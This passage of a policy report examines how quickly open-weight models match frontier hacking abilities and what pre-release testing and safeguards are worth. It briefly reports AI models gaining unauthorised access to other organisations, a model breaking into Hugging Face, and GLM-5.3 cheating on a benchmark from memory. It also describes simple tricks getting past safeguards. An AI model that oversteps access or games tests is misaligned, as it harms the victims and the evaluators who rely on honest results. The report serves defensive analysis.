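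People who have a model's weights may also still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the graphics card in a home computer can hold. Running such a model takes a rack of expensive hardware or an account with a provider that has one. In 2025, the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Capabilities therefore reach well-equipped organisations first and hobbyists some months later.

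### What a lag in months can hide

On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, shows a much larger gap in hacking ability.

The institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asks it to turn them into working attacks. Models score higher the closer they get to a complete attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's computer. The American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

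In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. But the simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the early failures.

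The institutes switched off the American companies' monitoring and filters for these tests, but the public gets versions with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that kept refusing.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. Once a benchmark is public, its contents can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train the model on similar problems. This seems to have happened with GLM-5.2. On a well-known public test of software engineering, it scored 75%, against 87% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had described its model as falling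 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Testers who want to keep a private benchmark's questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. *How far behind are open models* acknowledges that this may exaggerate the longer lag measured on private benchmarks.

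The same model can also compare very differently depending on the skill tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Two months later, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its broader hacking index. Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack from it, and a benchmark that most good models can pass will make them all look close. Long tasks tend to separate them, as AISI's simulated networks did. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled there because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also considers the evidence from the networks weaker because there are only a few of them.

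The effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities can matter more than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens for each task instead of two million. The length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take people, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimates that this length has been doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens as the testers could do with an old open-weight model what the testers had seen only in the newest closed one. AISI says that its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

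The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. It had looked even closer in October, when customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only one closed model scored higher on one index.

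Researchers even disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent AI history into three eras and finds that in each new era open models took half as long as in the one before to match the first closed model, though three eras are very few from which to infer a trend. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings can be right, because an open model may quickly match the closed model that began an era when closed developers have already released better ones.

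All of these methods measure the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched. Nobody can yet know how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Most of the methods also measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka points out that the developers may have had private models with the same scores earlier. If so, the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its open release is longer than the published lag. A company that tests early could therefore give warning before its model becomes public.

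### Copying from stronger models

Distillation helps explain why followers catch up faster than their budgets would suggest. It could also explain why Kimi K3 was comparatively poor at attacking software when it was good at so much else. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Fable's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of attacks. According to The Decoder, which suggests this explanation, the test results support it.

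They are consistent with it, but the allegation remains unproven, and GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with hacking skills that CAISI measured as closer to the frontier than its general abilities. Closed models may simply have leapt ahead in hacking in April, and the open ones had not caught up by July. If The Decoder is right, though, a closed developer's safeguards both stop its own customers from misusing a model and keep the most dangerous skills out of its competitors' training data. That would give developers a further reason to test whether those safeguards work.

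### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Since 2022 the United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. Despite having much less computing power, Chinese companies have produced the leading open-weight models, though the shortage of chips may have delayed them. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to American export controls.

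A shortage of chips can also encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve itself. Restricting chips might therefore slow a model's training but give its developer a stronger reason to publish it once it is trained.

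Developers' decisions about their weights have a more direct effect, and Chinese developers have sometimes held back. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Researchers later showed that the model could build working attacks on the Firefox browser. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write such attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot therefore did pre-release testing, although it is one of the companies that sceptics expect to make testing elsewhere pointless. The account comes from Moonshot's own launch announcement, and someone who has the weights may be able to train the skill back in. Still, the most dangerous skills may take longer to spread than the general lag of two or three months, at least for a while.

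Raschka's figures show roughly how much the lag depends on a few companies. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December. If no Chinese company had published its weights, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. It might have been longer if Amazon learned anything from the Chinese models. But six months is not very long, and a single company could shorten the lag by publishing its weights while the others withheld theirs.

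Companies also may not keep giving away models that cost so much to train. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term gap between open and closed models as more a question of economics than of ability, and suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. The lag could instead shrink. Cheaper training will bring more companies within reach of the frontier, and any of them might release its model's weights. Distillation may improve. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and posted them online, that would eliminate the lag immediately.

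### Which sense of "inevitable" does this support?

The evidence that capabilities eventually spread is very strong. The cost of training a model to a given level has fallen for many years because chips and algorithms have improved, and no single company controls either. If either trend continues, today's AI hacking skills should eventually become cheap and widely available.

Most AI capabilities in 2025 and 2026, including much of hacking, appear to have spread within months. This is less certain for the most advanced attacks, which Kimi K3 could not carry out in July 2026. There is too little evidence to say much about biology.

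It is harder to establish whether capabilities would spread regardless of what any one developer does, because nobody can observe how long the lag would have been if a particular company had acted differently. Several companies can now train models near the frontier, so one closed developer's restraint probably won't hold back a general capability for long. But if followers learn partly by copying, a leader that guards its outputs may delay them. A single company that publishes its work can also help everyone else reach a capability sooner.

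The lags give almost no support to the claim that capabilities will spread no matter what developers and governments do. They come from a period when Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and Amazon were free to publish their models' weights and mostly chose to do so. The four-month average is therefore no guide to how fast capabilities would spread if the same companies agreed to hold back hacking skills, or if their governments required it.

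## What is a delay worth?

In 2025 and 2026, open-weight models matched many hacking capabilities within a few months of their first appearance. If the same happens with every dangerous capability, testing and safeguards would only delay criminals' access. The value of that delay depends on what people do in the meantime.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, starts *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) from a distinction between two kinds of target for AI policy. A policy has a frontier target if it concerns the most capable models at any given time. A government that wants to limit how many companies can train such models needs to watch only a small number of very large computing clusters. As the frontier moves, it watches the new largest clusters instead.

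A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That ability is just as dangerous in an old, cheap model as in a new one. Most of the misuse that testers look for involves abilities of this kind.

Policies aimed at a fixed level of AI capability become less effective as the cost of reaching that level falls, because officials have to watch more and more people. Toner imagines a history in which nuclear bombs need less uranium each year. Inspectors begin by guarding enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become both more invasive and less effective.

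Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone who wants to stack eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

Toner therefore accepts much of what sceptics of testing say about spread, and she opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely. But she thinks opponents of restriction end their argument too early, because if dangerous capabilities are going to spread, somebody still has to deal with the danger.

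### The adaptation buffer

Her answer is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period in which people can foresee a dangerous capability, or already know about it, but most attackers can't yet get it. During that time utilities can repair their systems, and governments can stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that protection depends on how long a harmful capability takes to spread after a large developer discovers it. Toner's buffer can begin earlier, because a good forecast may come before the model exists.

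Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end with limited, targeted restrictions. She considers it valuable for developers to keep the models that advance the frontier private, with open equivalents appearing only later. The other is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting specific dangers better. She praises companies for running uplift trials on biological weapons, and judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

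Pre-release testing can work at both ends of the buffer, by warning defenders sooner and by giving the developer grounds to restrict the model.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. Operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to change their security practices. A new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that AI systems that speed up AI research could produce dangerous capabilities faster than safety measures and governments can respond.

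Her argument also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control. She says people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much a buffer could be worth. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, though its lag of five months is within the range that recent measurements suggest. It has four quantities:

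- L is the lag in months before an open-weight model matches the capability.
- D is the number of months defenders need to protect themselves once they have a warning.
- n is the number of extra months before anyone notices the danger if nobody tests for it.
- s is the share of misuse that gets past the developer's safeguards.

Each month in which attackers can use the capability freely and defenders are not ready causes one unit of harm.

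In the first case, a developer releases its model without tests or safeguards, and attackers can use it from the day of release. Nobody notices the danger for n months, and defenders then need another D months to respond, so total harm is n + D.

Now suppose the developer tests the model, warns defenders on the day of release and puts safeguards on its service. Defenders start work at once. For the first L months attackers have only the guarded model and do s units of harm a month with it, or sL in all. Then an open-weight equivalent appears, and attackers do full harm for the remaining D − L months. If D is greater than L, the total is sL + D − L, or D − L(1 − s). If defenders finish before the equivalent appears, the total is sD.

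Subtracting one total from the other gives the gain from testing and safeguards together: n + L(1 − s).

With L = 5, D = 8, n = 3 and s = 0.1, harm falls from 11 units to 3.5. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Harm without testing or safeguards | Harm with both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3.5 | 68% |
| L = 3 | 11 | 5.3 | 52% |
| L = 0 | 11 | 8 | 27% |
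| D = 36 | 39 | 31.5 | 19% |
| n = 0 | 8 | 3.5 | 56% |
| s = 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 50% |

The gain does not depend on D, the time defenders need. If they need three years instead of eight months, testing and safeguards still prevent 7.5 units of harm, but that is 19% of the total instead of 68%. The precautions are just as useful as before, though a sceptic could fairly say that most of the harm happens anyway in that case.

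The sceptic's argument is mostly about L. Even if L is zero, and an open-weight equivalent appears on the same day as the original, harm still falls from 11 units to 8, because defenders hear about the danger three months earlier and so start earlier. This part of the gain would disappear only if n were also zero, meaning that everyone would notice the danger immediately without any testing.

Even a leading developer can take months to notice what its own models have done. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, it found three cases, some dating back to April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. One company's experience does not establish a typical value for n, but three months is at least plausible.

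The formula counts some of the benefit of safeguards as a benefit of testing. A developer could add safeguards without testing, so testing would contribute only the earlier warning and any improvement to the safeguards. Suppose untested safeguards let 60% of misuse through, and testing helps the developer reduce this to 10%. Testing then reduces harm from 9 units to 3.5, so it is worth 5.5 units instead of 7.5.

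### When nobody knows whether spread is avoidable

So far the model has assumed that the capability will certainly spread. Let p be the probability that this is true. The value of testing is then:

V = p × (value of delay) + (1 − p) × (value of prevention)

If developers and governments could stop the capability from spreading, attackers would have only the guarded model until defenders were ready. In the original example, harm would fall from 11 units to 0.8, so prevention would be worth 10.2 units, compared with 7.5 for delay. Someone who is 90% sure that spread is unavoidable should value testing at about 7.8 units, hardly more than the 7.5 units for someone who is completely sure.

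The difference is much bigger when defenders are slow. If they need 36 months, prevention is worth 35.4 units and delay is still worth 7.5. If spread is 90% certain, the one-in-ten chance of prevention raises the value of testing to 10.3 units, more than a third above the value of delay alone. This somewhat overstates the value of testing, because a government that could prevent the spread might ignore the test results, so the value of prevention should be discounted for that possibility.

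V is close to zero only if both parts of the sum are. Certainty that the capability will spread removes only the prevention part. For a harmful capability, the delay part disappears only if people would notice the danger almost at once without testing, and either the lag is negligible or the safeguards stop almost nothing. V is also close to zero if the capability does little harm, as turned out to be the case with GPT-2, but developers generally have to test a model to find that out.

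The benefits of testing must also outweigh its drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building the means of evaluation too early. That seems right for the tests themselves, which cost little compared with the damage from a major attack, but less clearly right for long delays after the tests.

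### Will defenders use the time?

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that defenders start work as soon as they get a warning. If they instead do nothing until an open-weight version appears in month five, harm is 0.5 units before that date and 8 afterwards, and the gain shrinks from 7.5 units to 2.5.

Defenders are often slow to fix software flaws, even those they know about. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon. The study looked at flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, so the need to fix them was clear. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical ones, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, before the most capable hacking models appeared.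 AI has since made it easier to find flaws than to repair them. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and several had asked the company to slow down.

D also varies widely between defenders. A browser company might protect most of its users within weeks, but many systems go unpatched for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Adopting AI for defence can also be slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from medicine, where AI often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use after it matches human diagnosticians in research. Some researchers think that organisations and regulators take years to adapt, whatever the technology. But the rapid uptake of AI in some sectors suggests that organisations can move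 faster when they see concrete benefits.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) says a six-month lag might give defenders time to prepare, but the catch is "who counts as a defender". A company with early access to a model can use that time, while a small water utility may not know that the lag has begun.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the race between defenders and attackers explicit. Giving selected defenders a model early creates a real head start only if they deploy some protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If both times are random, the probability of this is:

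μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The average time for each side is one divided by its rate. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending the window forever would barely help, because attackers usually get the capability elsewhere within the first year.

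With the eight months and five months of the earlier example as averages, this formula gives a one-year window about a 38% chance of success. When the times vary, some defenders finish before the capability spreads and avoid the period of full exposure entirely, which none do in the simpler model with its fixed dates.

Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model may delay the wrong people. A state agency or a rich criminal group may have other routes to a similar capability, such as theft or distillation, while a poorly funded defender often has none. But casual misusers usually lack other routes too, so an open release gives them almost the whole capability at once.

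Which effect matters more depends on the assumptions. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping the model closed varied between 8% and 32%. Nobody has measured several of the most important inputs, including how long capable attackers take to find a substitute.

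Commey's model assumes the developer already knows what its AI system can do, so it has no equivalent of n. It is a serious challenge to the assumption that withholding a system always improves safety, but a weaker challenge to the case for testing, because a developer choosing among those four policies needs to know how dangerous the system is and how well its safeguards work.

Defenders may also never finish. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said in June 2026 that open-weight models would reach advanced hacking ability in 7 to 10 months. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he predicted AI could eventually create a "permanent defender advantage", because software companies would find flaws before shipping products. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, was more cautious that October. Lambert thought efforts to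 patch the internet had accelerated, but expected the steep rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If each new model exposes another batch of flaws, defenders have to start again, and a single figure for D is too optimistic.

### Can a warning help attackers?

Warnings reach attackers as well as defenders. A software patch also serves as a warning, because comparing the program before and after the patch often reveals the flaw. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then exposed. According to a tracker cited by Aspen Digital, the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first use in an attack is under a day.

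*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a mathematical game. A developer first decides how long defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Defenders then race to patch each software flaw before attackers exploit it. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. An attacker can find the flaw and build an attack, or skip the search by reverse-engineering the shipped patch.

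Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender much, because the defender has more to do. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale, and defenders ended up about as badly off as before. Giving defenders a head start did help. When they got Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, while attackers had only the previous model, the frequency fell back to 0.27.

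The direction of that result is more convincing than the figure of 24 weeks, which depends on an assumed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate from benchmark results how good each AI model was at each step, rather than measuring it. The game also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window. If an open-weight equivalent appeared after five months, the last two weeks or so would be worth nothing.

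In the earlier example, testing and safeguards cut harm from 11 units to 3.5, so a warning would cancel the benefit only if it made attackers more than three times as destructive each month. If publicity instead helped rivals copy the capability, and the lag shrank from five months to three, harm would rise from 3.5 units to 5.3. Developers can reduce both risks by telling the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else.

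### What people lose while they wait

A delay also withholds any good the model would have done. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about any attempt to limit how AI spreads. In cybersecurity, the good and bad uses are especially similar. When the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, which they thought could weaken the country's defences (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

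Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that AI hacking tools help defenders more than attackers. There are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI. Saxe wants frontier hacking capabilities to be widely available through closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. This is close to the tested and safeguarded release in the worked example, so it is an argument against long restrictions but gives little reason to skip the tests. Saxe also wants American companies to release more open-weight models, which would shorten the lag.

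Safeguards can also hinder the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, as Commey recounts. A good test of safeguards would therefore also measure how often they block legitimate work.

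The worked example can show when withholding a model completely makes sense. If safeguards stop 90% of misuse, releasing the model with them causes 0.5 units of harm during the five-month lag. Withholding it for those five months prevents that harm but also deprives the public of the model's benefits, so it is worthwhile only if those benefits are below 0.1 units a month. If the safeguards stop only 20% of misuse, withholding the model prevents 4 units of harm and is worthwhile only if the benefits are below 0.8 units a month. A developer that has not tested its safeguards doesn't know which of these cases it is in.

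## What happened after Claude Mythos Preview was withheld?

In April 2026, Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company gave the model only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with some of the same skills.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

An exploit is a working attack built on a software flaw. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Anthropic reported in May that the model had also been tested on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's equivalent software, and could run arbitrary code through 21 of them. Only one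 other model could do this, for two flaws, and it needed a proprietary scaffold.

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others would use Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic explain that the company expected many other models to gain similar cyber capabilities eventually and wanted defenders to start first. Anthropic therefore accepted much of what sceptics of testing say about the spread of capabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the independent developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction.

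Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview. It became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. They may have been right that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so a criminal who wanted these capabilities without monitoring still had to wait for an open one.

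Mythos Preview was also improving. In May the British institute tested a newer version, which completed that simulation, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Flaws found, fixed and installed

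A flaw remains useful to attackers until someone has found it, written a fix and installed the fix on the machines people use. Project Glasswing found flaws very quickly. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The update gives no total for how many of those 10,000 the partners had fixed, but it includes some examples. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches.

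The figures are more complete for open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

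The 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the 530, and the patched flaws were about 1% of the possible flaws the model had flagged.

The update has no figure for how many users had installed the patches. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and it would have let an attacker host a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each device stays exposed until someone updates it.

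The count of 75 was early, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. It also thought it had missed some, because maintainers don't always announce a fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days after reporting it before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period ended on 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report at that point, so many of the deadlines fell after the Chinese model came out.

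Companies that were repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. This slightly supports the sceptics of withholding, because those repairs did not require access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later began shifting its support for Glasswing's members from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

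Defenders then lost some of their lead because the American government's export controls of 12 June cut off access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore access for roughly 100 vetted American organisations, as SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts.

### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos in June?

Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Project Glasswing began. SecureWorld said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and that this changed the case for restricting access to Mythos. A commentary in Lawfare described keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". It argued that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on cybersecurity, to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

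The claim about GLM-5.2 rested on tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry, described in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Cyber Security News reports a score of 39% for GLM-5.2 and about 32% to 37% for Mythos. The score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. It covers one kind of flaw, which lets a person see or change someone else's records. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents for each flaw it found, compared with a dollar or more.

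Cheap detection of common flaws helps criminals, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because it could turn flaws into attacks. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 was, at best, roughly as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which had built two Firefox exploits compared with Mythos Preview's 181. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a compatible result, with GLM-5.2 doing better on self-contained technical tasks than on attacks with many stages.

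### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. At least part of the improvement therefore came from Z.ai's own work rather than from copying. The company said the model was so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had meanwhile published a warning about open-weight models with such skills.

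According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym test) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

The same skills help defenders. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of these flaws may duplicate what Glasswing's partners had found, but there are enough of them to suggest that four months of searching with Mythos had left many flaws undiscovered.

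CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI gave the model three tries at each ExploitBench flaw and counted the best. The model averaged about 9.8 points out of 16.

Anthropic's own analysis followed on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks without human help. In simulated attacks, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers think the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety testing before it published the weights, but these results suggest the safeguards remained weak.

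*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how Japan's AI Safety Institute compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, with up to 300 exchanges per attempt, and a program ran the submitted code to see what it could do. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2's 2.80. When staff read the logs, they saw that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool for 32 of the flaws. They changed how their software handled the model's reasoning and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If staff hadn't checked the logs, the institute might have told the Japanese government that the new model posed little risk.

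Several groups have now published how often a model reaches ExploitBench's most serious result, running any code:

| Model | Tester | Flaws, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | ExploitBench's developers | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese institute | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | British and American institutes | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japanese institute | 7 |

The figure for Mythos Preview combines two versions of the test, so some of the model's lead over GLM-5.3 may come from more attempts. The change from none to seven between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is easier to interpret because the same institute tested both models the same way. Working through all 41 flaws with GLM-5.3 cost about $680.

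Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole cyber operation. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

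Some of these scores may overstate the model's abilities. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had relied on its memory of the original code. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, because the flaws it tests are publicly known. The benchmark also runs one component of Chrome alone, without the protections that surround it in a real browser.

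### Attacks built from fixes that users did not yet have

An experiment by Epoch AI avoided both problems. A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, and open-source developers often publish the repaired code before users receive the update. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap.

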